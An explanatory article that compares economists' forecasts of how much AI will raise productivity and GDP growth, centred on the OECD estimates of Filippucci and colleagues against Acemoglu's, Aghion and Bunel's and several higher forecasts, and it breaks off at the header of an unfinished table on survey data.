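# Francesco Filippucci's OECD estimates of AI-driven growth compared with Acemoglu's and with higher forecasts

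## The forecasts and the formula behind them

Since 2023, economists have published estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth, most of them covering ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects nearly 1.5 points. A team at the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has published estimates between the two.

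Francesco Filippucci, the first-named member of that team, is an economist in the OECD's Economics Department who works on productivity and labour markets. He holds a doctorate from the Paris School of Economics and has also worked for the Italian government. He produced the estimates with Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, and in later papers with Katharina Laengle and Muhammed Yildirim. The papers carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, so "the OECD estimate" here means these authors' estimate.

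### What the figures measure

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when an economy gets more out of the same workers, machines and buildings. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour, and it can rise for a second reason: each worker may have more capital to work with, which economists call capital deepening. GDP growth is the growth of total output, so it also includes any growth in the workforce. With the amount of labour held fixed, the three fit together like this:

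growth of GDP = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of the capital stock)

Because labour is fixed, GDP and output per worker rise by the same percentage. Firms tend to invest more when productivity improves, so labour productivity usually rises more than TFP, about one and a half times as much in the OECD team's figures.

The forecasts also use different time units, so similar-looking figures can describe very different gains. Acemoglu estimates a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, so TFP would end the decade 0.66% higher than it would have been without AI, or about 0.07% extra a year. The top of the OECD's 2024 range is a gain of 0.6 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would leave TFP about 6% higher, about nine times Acemoglu's estimate.

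### The headline figures

The low estimate comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The OECD series starts with *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a working paper on the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the G7 countries, and a review article followed, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) returned to the United States with projections for 65 industries, and *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) covered the OECD and G20 economies.

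In *AI and Growth* (2024), the French economists Aghion and Bunel made one estimate from tasks, using Acemoglu's formula, and another from the record of earlier technologies. The Goldman Sachs figure and the narrower of two McKinsey ranges are taken from the economist Tom Cunningham's survey, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). McKinsey's wider range, which covers AI together with other automation, is taken from Acemoglu.

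| Forecast | Date | Economy | Measure | Figure | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | United States | TFP | 0.66% in total, about 0.064 points a year | 10 years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, first paper | 2024 | United States | TFP | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 10 years |
| Same paper | 2024 | United States | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 points a year | 10 years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 paper | 2025 | United States and United Kingdom | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 10 years |
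| Filippucci and colleagues, review | 2025 | United States | TFP | 0.3–0.7 points a year | 10 years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, industry paper | 2026 | United States | TFP | Up to 0.9 points a year | 10 years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, trade paper | 2026 | OECD and G20 countries | Real income per head | 0.1–0.95 points a year, depending on the country | 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 2024 | Advanced economies | TFP | 0.68 points a year | 10 years |
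| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 2024 | Advanced economies | Labour productivity | 0.8–1.3 points a year | 10 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | United States | Labour productivity | Just under 1.5 points a year | 10 years after widespread adoption |
| McKinsey, generative AI only | 2023 | Global | Labour productivity | 0.1–0.6 points a year | Annual rate |
| McKinsey, AI and other automation | 2023 | Advanced economies | GDP | 1.5–3.4 points a year | 10 years |

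The TFP rows for the United States are directly comparable, and there the OECD's 2024 range is about four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. The upper end of the OECD team's estimates has since risen from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points is for labour productivity, so it should be compared with the OECD's 0.9, the top of its labour productivity range, rather than with the 0.6 for TFP. The two estimates also cover different periods. The bank's ten years begin once businesses have widely adopted the technology, while the OECD's include the slow early stretch of adoption. Filippucci and colleagues have used both measures when citing other people's work. Their 2025 brief on the G7 gives a range in the literature of 0.1 points to about 1 point of labour productivity growth, while their trade paper gives less than 0.1 to about 0.6 points of TFP growth. Both ranges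 rest on Acemoglu, on Aghion and Bunel, and on the 2024 OECD paper, and they differ mainly in the measure used.

Aghion and Bunel's two results measure different things, though Cunningham lists them as a single range of 0.68 to 1.3. The 0.68 is for TFP, while the other result, 0.8 to 1.3, comes from historical data on labour productivity. Growth in the United States rose by 0.8 percentage points, from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, when computers and the internet spread. Growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points, from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, with electricity.

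McKinsey is known for high forecasts because of its estimate of 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points, which includes other kinds of automation. Its range for generative AI alone, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, is lower than the OECD's 0.4 to 0.9.

Press summaries make the mixing worse. An article by MIT's business school compares Acemoglu's gain of roughly 1% of US GDP with Goldman Sachs's 7% of global GDP. But the extracts in Cunningham's survey show that the bank projects US productivity to be about 15% higher after ten years, so the like-for-like gap is about twice as wide as the article suggests.

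The trade paper's figures differ from all of these because they measure real income per head, which depends on what a country's exports will buy as well as on what its workers produce. A country can therefore gain from cheaper AI-intensive imports even if its own productivity doesn't rise. The paper's range of 0.1 to 0.95 also shows how results vary across countries in one central scenario, whereas the 2024 range is for a single country under several scenarios.

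### Hulten's theorem

Most evidence on AI and productivity concerns single tasks, such as answering customers or writing code. To get from there to a whole economy, Acemoglu relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. To a first approximation, the economy's productivity gain is the sum of the gains in its parts, each weighted by its size. In symbols:

d ln TFP = Σ χᵢ × πᵢ

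Here d ln TFP is the proportional change in TFP, χᵢ is the share of task i in GDP, and πᵢ is the proportional cost saving on that task. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. The result is the same whether the saving comes from AI replacing bookkeepers or helping them work faster.

When bookkeeping gets cheaper, prices shift, firms buy more of some things and less of others, and workers change jobs. The formula leaves out these effects, which drop out for small changes under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. In such an economy, labour and capital are already used where they are worth most, so moving a little of either from one task to another gains about as much as it loses.

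They may not when changes are large and uneven. In slides for a May 2025 talk, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) present the same weighted sum, taken over industries instead of tasks, as the first-order part of their estimate. They add a model of the links between sectors to capture the rest.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Applying the average cost saving to every task that AI affects reduces the sum to those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by that saving. Acemoglu calculates each factor from two numbers.

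Acemoglu uses the first pair of numbers to calculate the share of tasks that AI will affect. He estimates from a study of occupations that tasks making up 20% of the US economy, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI. He then assumes that using AI will be profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years, a figure he borrows from research on computer vision.

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

So AI affects 4.6% of the economy within the decade. The second pair of figures gives the saving. Two experiments suggest that AI assistants cut labour costs by 27% on average, but labour makes up only 53.5% of costs in the industries with exposed tasks.

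0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

A task that costs $100 therefore involves $53.50 of labour, and saving 27% of that brings the bill down by about $14.40. Multiplying the two results gives the TFP gain over ten years:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu scales down the task-level gain by the labour share, 0.535. Filippucci and colleagues start from a similar gain, 30%, but do not scale it down. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office space, so the faster work saves capital as well as labour and the gain counts in full towards TFP. Dropping the 0.535 from Acemoglu's calculation would by itself raise his result from 0.66% to about 1.2%.

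It also explains a discrepancy that readers will meet elsewhere. Many accounts of Acemoglu's work give 0.71% in total and 0.07 points a year, the figures in an earlier version of the paper. Aghion and Bunel, who worked from that version, quote its labour share as 0.57, and putting 0.57 in place of 0.535 turns 0.66% into 0.71%. (The published annual figure of 0.064 is slightly low on its own terms, since a tenth of 0.66 is 0.066.)

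Acemoglu also considers a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster. Including it raises the average labour saving to 36% and the ten-year TFP gain to 0.89%. He leaves it out of the baseline because the task was narrow and the assistant had trained extensively on similar material. In another variant, the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, so AI might be profitable for 30% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, and the TFP gain is also about 0.9%. Making both changes raises the gain to roughly 1.2%, which is still little more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

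Acemoglu's preferred variant lowers the estimate by assuming that AI saves less labour on hard tasks. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success and a simple path to it, such as drafting a standard letter rather than diagnosing a patient. He classes about 73% of the exposed tasks as easy, so easy tasks account for 3.3% of GDP and hard ones for 1.3%. For the hard tasks he assumes a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer-service experiment found. This is equivalent to 3.7% of total cost.

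(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

He makes plain that the 7% is a guess, since almost no evidence existed on hard tasks. It hardly affects the result, because easy tasks supply nine-tenths of the total. If hard tasks yielded nothing, the total would still be close to 0.5%.

Acemoglu calls these figures upper bounds because firms adopt new technology slowly and at some cost. They are upper bounds only for the channels he counts, automation and help with existing tasks. He leaves out faster scientific progress because he considers it unlikely to matter on a large scale within ten years, and he does not estimate the gains from useful new kinds of work.

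### From TFP to GDP

To estimate the GDP gain, Acemoglu has to assume how much extra capital firms will install. In his simple case, the capital stock grows at the same rate as output. Under the equation given earlier, the GDP gain then equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. With a capital share of 0.43, the multiplier is about 1.75, so a TFP gain of 0.66% becomes a GDP gain of 1.16%, and 0.53% becomes 0.93%.

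If firms instead invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the gain reaches 1.56%, or 1.4% with the allowance for hard tasks. Acemoglu's full range for GDP is 0.93 to 1.56% over ten years, or roughly 0.09 to 0.16 points a year, compared with the OECD's 0.4 to 0.9 points a year for labour productivity. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. At that pace, the economy would be a third larger after ten years even without AI.

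Acemoglu considers the TFP number the better guide to how much people will benefit, because households must first consume less to fund the extra capital.

Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's TFP formula and change only the numbers that go into it. The lowest values they consider plausible yield 0.07 percentage points a year, and the highest yield 1.24. Their central choice gives the 0.68 in the table, ten times his result. Most of that gap comes from two inputs, the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of those tasks where using it will be profitable.

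## How many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each

Acemoglu assumes that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and Aghion and Bunel assume 60%. The two numbers come from research teams that rated different things, so part of the gap is unrelated to what AI can do.

### How researchers rate tasks

Acemoglu's 20% starts from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, rated the work in American jobs using O*NET, a US government database. O*NET breaks each occupation into tasks and links those tasks to more general work activities. Human raters, and separately GPT-4, judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task or activity takes without lowering its quality. They could answer that a language model could do this by itself, that it could do so only with extra software built around it, or that it could not. The ratings don't distinguish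 between replacing a worker and helping one.

The number of tasks AI affects depends on how one counts those that need extra software. Eloundou and colleagues offer a low measure that excludes these tasks, a high one that includes them all, and a middle one that counts each as half.

Filippucci and colleagues use the middle measure as their baseline and the high one for what they call expanded capabilities. They prefer the human ratings because GPT-4's answers shifted somewhat with the wording of the prompt. They average the ratings for each occupation, then for each industry based on its mix of occupations, and then for each country based on the size of its industries. In the baseline, exposure ranges from 20% of tasks in India to 40% in Luxembourg. With expanded capabilities, it ranges from just over 30% to 60%.

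Most of the variation in exposure between countries comes from their mix of industries. Across the OECD and G20, baseline exposure averages 52% in information and communication services and 48% in finance, but only about 10% to 20% in construction. The United States has one of the larger concentrations of exposed industries.

Acemoglu gets a lower figure from the same source because he sets a task's exposure to zero if AI affects half or fewer of its activities. A task with two of its five activities affected adds nothing to his total, although AI could still save some time on it. His 20% exposure estimate for the United States equals the OECD team's baseline for India, the least exposed country in their sample.

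Both counts reflect what language models could do in 2023. The expanded version allows for some progress since then, but only in software. The OECD team also added robots in one scenario of their 2024 paper. They left robots out of the trade paper because they could not tell whether advances in generative AI would carry over to machines. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) is broader. It rates occupations against a set of indicators of AI capabilities, and finds that some are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

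### Where the 60% comes from

Aghion and Bunel consider values between 18.5% and 68% for the share of tasks AI affects. The low end comes from another study that rated O*NET tasks. The high end and their central choice of 60% come from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, who put the United Kingdom at 68% and the United States at about 60%. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the IMF team rated abilities rather than tasks, but use the number as a share of tasks and assume that the share of GDP is similar.

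Pizzinelli and colleagues started from an index that links uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to the human abilities each occupation requires, such as memory or understanding speech. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that AI also has. They classed occupations that scored above the median occupation as highly exposed, then calculated the share of workers in them.

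The 60% is therefore a share of workers, and it counts a person's whole job even if AI could speed up only a small part of it. The cut-off is the median exposure across occupations, so about half of all occupations will lie above it however good or bad AI becomes. The figure shows that Americans tend to work in the more exposed half of occupations, but it doesn't estimate how much time AI would save them.

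It can't properly replace Acemoglu's 20% task share, which his formula multiplies by a saving on each task. The task share could still be high. It reaches 60% in the most exposed country on the OECD team's expanded measure, which assumes a good deal of extra software, but their baseline supports at most 40%.

The effect on the forecast is easy to calculate, because exposure enters the formula as a simple multiplier. With 40% in place of 20%, Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain would double from 0.66% to 1.33%. With Aghion and Bunel's 60%, it triples:

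0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0199, or 1.99%

### The experiments on single tasks

The three teams base their estimates of the gain on each task on largely the same few studies, which compare people working with and without an AI tool. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two results, 14% for customer-service agents and 40% for professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel add the coding experiment that Acemoglu leaves out of his baseline, which found a 56% gain, and arrive at 40%.

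Adding that experiment would bring the average to only about 37%. The rest of the difference comes from the customer-service study. Acemoglu uses its average effect, while Aghion and Bunel use 25%, the level the agents reached after a few months with the tool. Using 25% is sensible for a ten-year forecast, since workers will have plenty of time to learn.

The OECD team's 30% is based on a broader set of studies. *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reviews seven studies, and the table gives each result as originally reported and then as extra output per hour.

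| Task | Workers and tool | Design | Reported result | As extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Call-centre staff, mostly in the Philippines, with an AI assistant | Gradual rollout | 15% more output | 15% |
| Coding | Developers recruited through Upwork, with GitHub Copilot | Randomised trial | 56% less time | 126% |
| Professional writing | US graduates, with ChatGPT | Online randomised trial | 40% less time | 67% |
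| Business consulting | US consultants, with GPT-4 and help with prompts | Randomised trial | 39% better answers | 39% |
| Emails and work with texts | UK adults of working age, with ChatGPT | Online randomised trial | 29% less time | 41% |
| Coding | Staff at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm, with GitHub Copilot | Randomised trial | 26% more output | 26% |
| Coding | Staff at Ant Group in China, with CodeFuse | Comparison with a group without the tool, before and after | 53% more output (in logarithms) | 70% |

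The reported results average 37%, or 31% without the three coding studies. The coding estimates are imprecise. The 56% result, for example, has a standard error of 17 points, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 89%. The average also combines a measure of answer quality, from the consulting study, with measures of speed or volume from the others.

Filippucci and colleagues consider 30% cautious. Several of the studies also found improvements in the quality of work, which a measure of speed misses, and newer models may help more. But 30% could also be too high, because researchers picked tasks that suited the tools, and all seven studies, run between 2020 and 2023, had closer supervision than most offices provide.

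The gains in most of the studies are also smaller than the exposure ratings imply. Eloundou's raters counted work as exposed only if AI could at least halve the time it takes, and just one of the seven studies found a saving that large. The forecasters therefore assume a gain of about 30% on tasks that, according to the raters, AI should make at least twice as fast. Either the raters were too optimistic or the early experiments understate what AI can do. If the raters were right and AI saved half the labour on every exposed task, Acemoglu's calculation would give 1.2% instead of 0.66%.

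The running calculation already assumes 60% exposure. Raising the saving from 27% to Aghion and Bunel's 40% increases the ten-year gain from 1.99% to 2.95%.

### Time saved and output gained

The last column of the table corrects an approximation in the earlier forecasts. Someone who needed ten hours for a report and now needs six has saved 40% of the time. In the original ten hours, that person could now write 1.67 reports, which is 67% more output. In general:

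extra output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time saved) − 1

A small time saving raises output by nearly the same percentage, but the gap widens as savings grow. A 5% time saving means 5.3% more output, while a 56% saving more than doubles output. Filippucci and colleagues point out that Acemoglu treats 40% less time as a 40% productivity gain, as do Aghion and Bunel. In Filippucci and colleagues' table, converting time savings to output gains raises the average of the seven studies from 37% to 57% (the rows shown average 55%), and the average without coding from 31% to 41%.

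The correction is right for a single task but only partly applies to a whole firm or economy. Suppose a firm's work takes 100 hours, ten of them spent on reports, and AI cuts those ten to six. If the firm needs no more reports than before, it does the same work in 96 hours and its productivity rises by 4.2%, close to the 4% that Acemoglu's method gives (10% of the work times a 40% saving). The larger figure, 67% of one-tenth or 6.7%, holds only if the firm keeps spending ten hours on reports and the additional reports are as valuable as the original ones. Most firms probably fall in between, so the older forecasts understate the gain by less than the table implies.

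### Labour costs and other costs

The experiments measure workers' time, so forecasters must also decide whether other costs fall with it. Acemoglu multiplies the saving by labour's 53.5% share of costs, and Aghion and Bunel use 57%. The OECD team has no such term. For each country and industry, Filippucci and colleagues calculate:

productivity gain = task-level gain × exposure × rise in the adoption rate

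Counting the whole 30% towards TFP matters more than the choice between 27% and 30%. On a task that costs $100, AI saves about $14 in Acemoglu's calculation, $23 in Aghion and Bunel's and $30 in the OECD team's. The OECD figure is higher than Aghion and Bunel's even though they start from 40%.

Whether faster work also saves capital depends on the kind of capital. As the OECD team argues, a clerk who finishes early frees a desk and a computer for other work. But capital costs also include warehouses, patents and machinery, and a company still needs as many of these when its staff write letters faster. The right multiplier is probably between Acemoglu's 0.535 and the OECD team's implicit 1.

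The labour share explains little of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Raising it from 0.535 to 0.57 moves the running total from 2.95% to 3.15%. The rest of the gap to Aghion and Bunel's result of about 6.8% over ten years comes entirely from the share of exposed tasks on which using AI is profitable.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu assumes that AI saves 27% of labour on easy tasks and about a quarter as much, 7%, on hard ones. He argues that when success depends on context and nobody can score it reliably, AI has to learn from what people have done. He expects it to perform about as well as an average person, which leaves little room for a gain.

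Evidence from 2025 is conflicting. Filippucci and colleagues cite experiments on legal work, which is hard to score objectively, with gains of 34% to 140%, far above 7%. But the research group METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools on projects they knew well. That study was small, and the tools dated from early 2025. Imas reviews this kind of research in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and describes the results as mixed but leaning heavily towards gains, some modest and some above 50%.

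Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this more closely with a larger experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked alone, while others had one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and $30 for each good one. Experienced professionals marked the results out of seven.

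People finished sooner with AI, which raised their base pay per minute by 81%. Their marks also rose, from 3.3 to 3.9. The gains came mostly from analysis and writing, where AI added $0.83 a minute to base pay. On tasks that took several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI added $0.18 a minute, which Merali could not distinguish from zero.

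The second gain is about a fifth of the first, not far from Acemoglu's guess of a quarter. But Merali and Acemoglu divide tasks differently, and a task with many steps isn't necessarily hard to score. Participants also had only a chat window with limited access to tools, although AI companies already offered models that could operate software themselves. Merali warns that the experiment may understate what current models can do on multi-step tasks.

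The marks for analysis and writing are harder to reconcile with Acemoglu's reasoning. On these open-ended tasks, which only an expert could judge, professionals working alone averaged 3.5, while the best models working alone scored above 6. People who used AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse, so the way people used AI limited the quality of this kind of work.

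Even if hard tasks gained as much as easy ones, Acemoglu's estimate would rise only from 0.53% back to 0.66%. Larger savings across all exposed tasks would raise it more, and two projections from 2025 assume such savings.

### Projections from newer models

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimated time savings from actual use in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Its researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about an hour and a half, and the estimated time saving was about 80%, double the highest figure in the forecasts above. They calculated that US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if the whole economy adopted such models over ten years. In early 2026 Anthropic lowered the figure to a little over 1 point to allow for tasks on which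 Claude fails.

The 80% figure is probably too high for exposed tasks in general. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and a conversation doesn't show how long they spend checking and correcting the answer. The estimate also depends on Claude's judgement of how long people would take without AI.

Merali instead measured how the savings grew as models improved. Each year of progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. Continuing that trend for five years turns the 81% gain into 175%, which Merali uses as the average for the decade. The other numbers come from an early version of Acemoglu's paper:

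0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or 19.9%

The 19.9% total is about 30 times Acemoglu's result, but it uses 1.751, a gain in output, where the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. By the conversion above, 175% more output means 64% less time, and using 0.64 instead lowers the total to about 7%. The trend is also uncertain. It comes from models released over roughly three years, and the yearly improvement was not statistically significant for tasks with several steps in other software.

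Merali's calculation also omits the share of exposed tasks on which using AI is profitable, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. Including Acemoglu's 23% would make the corrected total about 1.7% over ten years. Low running costs are a good reason to expect a share above 23%, but firms also have to reorganise work and train staff before they can use AI on a task.

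## How widely firms will use AI within ten years

Firms won't use AI on every task it could speed up. Acemoglu allows for this by counting only the 23% of exposed tasks on which AI pays for itself. The OECD team's low scenario also uses 23%, but as the share of firms that will use AI in their core business functions after ten years.

### The profitable share

Acemoglu took his figure from research on computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) compared what a firm would pay for a vision system with what it pays people to do the same work. They identified 414 tasks in the O*NET database that the software might take over in US businesses, such as checking products for damage. People familiar with the jobs told them how accurate the work had to be, and they used this to estimate the cost of building and running a system for five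 years. The engineering alone would cost about $1.8 million at the start and $240,000 a year afterwards.

"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system that did all the checking would save around $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across US businesses, the vision tasks that would be cheaper to automate account for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

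That result holds at the costs of the time, with each firm building its own system. Acemoglu applies it to a date ten years ahead, and he cautions that a finding about computer vision may not carry over to other kinds of AI. The figure is probably too low for language models. Svanberg and colleagues calculate that if one system could do each task for the whole country, automation would pay for itself in 88% of vision work instead of 23%. They doubted that many firms would share vision systems, because a system trained on one firm's images may fail on another's. But they accept that language carries over between settings better than vision does, and a language model can already serve thousands of firms with little change.

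The 23% figure is also a poor match for the rest of Acemoglu's formula. Svanberg and colleagues modelled systems that replace people on a task, whereas Acemoglu's 27% saving comes from experiments in which AI helped people who kept doing the work. A firm that could not justify a custom-built system may still pay a monthly fee for an assistant.

### The OECD's adoption paths

The OECD team looked at how quickly American firms took up earlier technologies. In their slides, Filippucci and colleagues count from when a user-friendly version appeared, which was the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI. Ten years after that point, about 23% of firms used electricity and about 40% used computers or the internet. The team used these figures as the low and high AI adoption rates in its 2024 paper.

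In the OECD formula, the adoption rate replaces Acemoglu's profitable share. This treats firms that adopt AI as using it on all their exposed tasks, and other firms as gaining nothing. Filippucci and colleagues say they would prefer to measure how intensively firms use AI across those tasks, but statistical offices don't collect that data. They instead count firms that use AI in core functions, such as producing goods or delivering services, which excludes occasional uses like drafting an email with a chatbot. In 2024, about 4% of US firms used AI in core functions, and 9% used it for any purpose. In Europe the figures were 3% and 14%.

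For their 2025 paper on the G7, Filippucci and colleagues adjusted national survey figures where they could to make them comparable. The surveys asked about different uses of AI over different periods, and some left out small firms or whole industries. For the United Kingdom and Japan, they estimated adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries. They then placed each country on an S-shaped curve, on which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off.

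They also added a faster path, based on mobile phones, which reached 60% after ten years.

| Path | Earlier technology | Adoption after ten years | AI capabilities assumed | Extra labour productivity growth in G7 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23% | Baseline | 0.2–0.4 points a year |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 40% | Expanded | 0.5–1.0 points a year |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 60% | Expanded | 0.8–1.3 points a year |

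The fast path accounts for most of the rise in the team's top labour productivity figure, from 0.9 points in 2024 to 1.3, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two paths. It rests partly on mobile phone figures, which count individuals because no data exist for firms, and buying a phone takes much less effort than reorganising a company. The team also cites growth of about 50% in business use of AI between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States. Continuing along an S-curve from there would also give about 60% after ten years, but the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to where it will level off. In the later trade paper, the team treats the medium path as its central case.

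Filippucci and colleagues project the largest gains for the United States and the United Kingdom, at 0.4 to 1.3 points across the three paths. Their projected gains for several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller, including 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan. These countries have less finance, consulting and software in their economies, and the team expects their firms to adopt AI more slowly.

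### Adoption outside the G7

The 2026 trade paper applies the same curves to the OECD and G20 countries. Its range of 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year for real income per head assumes the medium path. The fast path raises the gains by about 50% on average, and the slow path lowers them by about 40%. The United States is near the top of the range, along with countries such as Switzerland, Ireland and Korea.

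Differences in adoption explain more of the spread in estimated AI-driven growth between countries than differences in industry. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that about 7% of Irish firms now use AI in core functions, compared with 0.2% in Mexico. They assume that adoption follows the same curve in every country, so countries that start late are still on its flat early part after ten years. They project that adoption will reach 30% to 60% in the leading countries by 2034, but 2% to 10% in Mexico and Colombia.

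Estimates of current AI adoption, the starting point for the projections, are unreliable for countries without good surveys. Using a statistical model, the team estimates current adoption in India at 0.04%. Yet several international surveys show adoption in India and China about 50% higher than in the United States, which would put India at about 9.3%. The team runs both versions and mostly discusses the one with higher adoption.

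Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD. However, a country that adopted no AI would gain little, because foreign competitors would undercut its exports. If firms also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers, and this effect is strong, productivity gains could triple in some Latin American countries.

The trade paper also counts only the rise in adoption from today's level, while the earlier papers counted the whole level reached after ten years. For a country where adoption rises from 6% to 40%, the newer method lowers the projected gain by 15%.

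### The case for 50%

Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's profitable share but argue that it will grow as AI gets cheaper. They rely on simulations by Svanberg and colleagues in which the total cost of a vision system falls by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel choose the 20% simulation because the cost of computing has fallen by about 22% a year. That simulation gives a profitable share of about 50% within ten years.

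Filippucci and his colleagues take their upper adoption value of 80% from the simulation in which costs halve every year. They link it to evidence that the computing power behind AI models doubles every nine to ten months. They concede that more computing power doesn't reduce costs by the same proportion, since returns diminish and energy costs money. They use 50% for their central estimate.

Acemoglu objects to the 50% for a similar reason: cheaper chips do not cut the total cost of using AI by the same proportion. The vision study supports him. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% already assumes that computing gets 22% cheaper every year over a system's life, and engineering and data costs affect the result more. When the researchers assumed free data and computing and cut the initial engineering cost to $165,000, the profitable share rose only to 49%, so cheaper chips alone could not raise it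 to 50%.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate may still be closer to the truth than Acemoglu's. The better argument for it is that firms can share a language model and so avoid most of the engineering cost.

Replacing 0.23 with 0.50 completes the calculation that began with Acemoglu's 0.66%. The ten-year gain rises from 3.15% to 6.84%:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.0684

Dividing by ten gives Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year. Because the inputs multiply one another, the contribution of each depends on the order in which they are changed. Changing the profitable share added 3.69 percentage points as the last step, but would have added only 0.78 points to Acemoglu's result as the first. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. On that basis, exposure explains about 47% of the gap between the two forecasts, the profitable share 33%, the savings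 on each task 17% and the labour share 3%.

Nearly half of the gap comes from the 60% exposure figure, which counts workers rather than tasks. With 40% exposure and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, the gain would be 4.56% over ten years, or about 0.46 percentage points a year, which is well inside the OECD's 2024 range.

### Forecasting from earlier technologies

In their second method, Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will raise annual labour productivity growth by as much as electricity did in 1920s Europe (1.3 percentage points) or information technology did in the United States after 1995 (0.8 points). This method doesn't require estimates of how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save or how widely firms will adopt it.

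Aghion and Bunel explain why such gains take time to appear. Early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, so installing electricity did little until small motors allowed each machine to run by itself. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. These changes took about thirty years. Machine learning, the approach behind today's AI, gained ground in the 1990s, so they expect its effects within the next few years. They also expect the boost to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI.

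The forecast depends heavily on the date chosen as the start of AI adoption. The OECD team uses the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and a thirty-year lag from then would put the productivity boom in the 2050s. Electricity can be the basis for both the OECD's slowest adoption path and Aghion and Bunel's highest growth estimate because the OECD team counts the firms that had adopted electricity after ten years, while Aghion and Bunel measure the boom that came later.

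The method also attributes the whole change in growth to one technology, although other things changed too. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War and reconstruction, but that can't isolate the effect of electricity in the 1920s. The gains from a technology also differ between countries. The OECD team points out that information technology raised productivity much less in Europe than in the United States because European firms were slower to adopt it.

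### What surveys show so far

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. It first asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, which is close to the OECD's idea of core functions. In November 2025 it widened the question to any business function. The share of businesses reporting AI use then rose from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

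Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives more recent census figures, and a post by the programmer Simon Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), gives figures by firm size. Two other sources report much wider use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) covers payments for AI products.

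| What counts as using AI | Firms covered | Date | Share of firms | Source |
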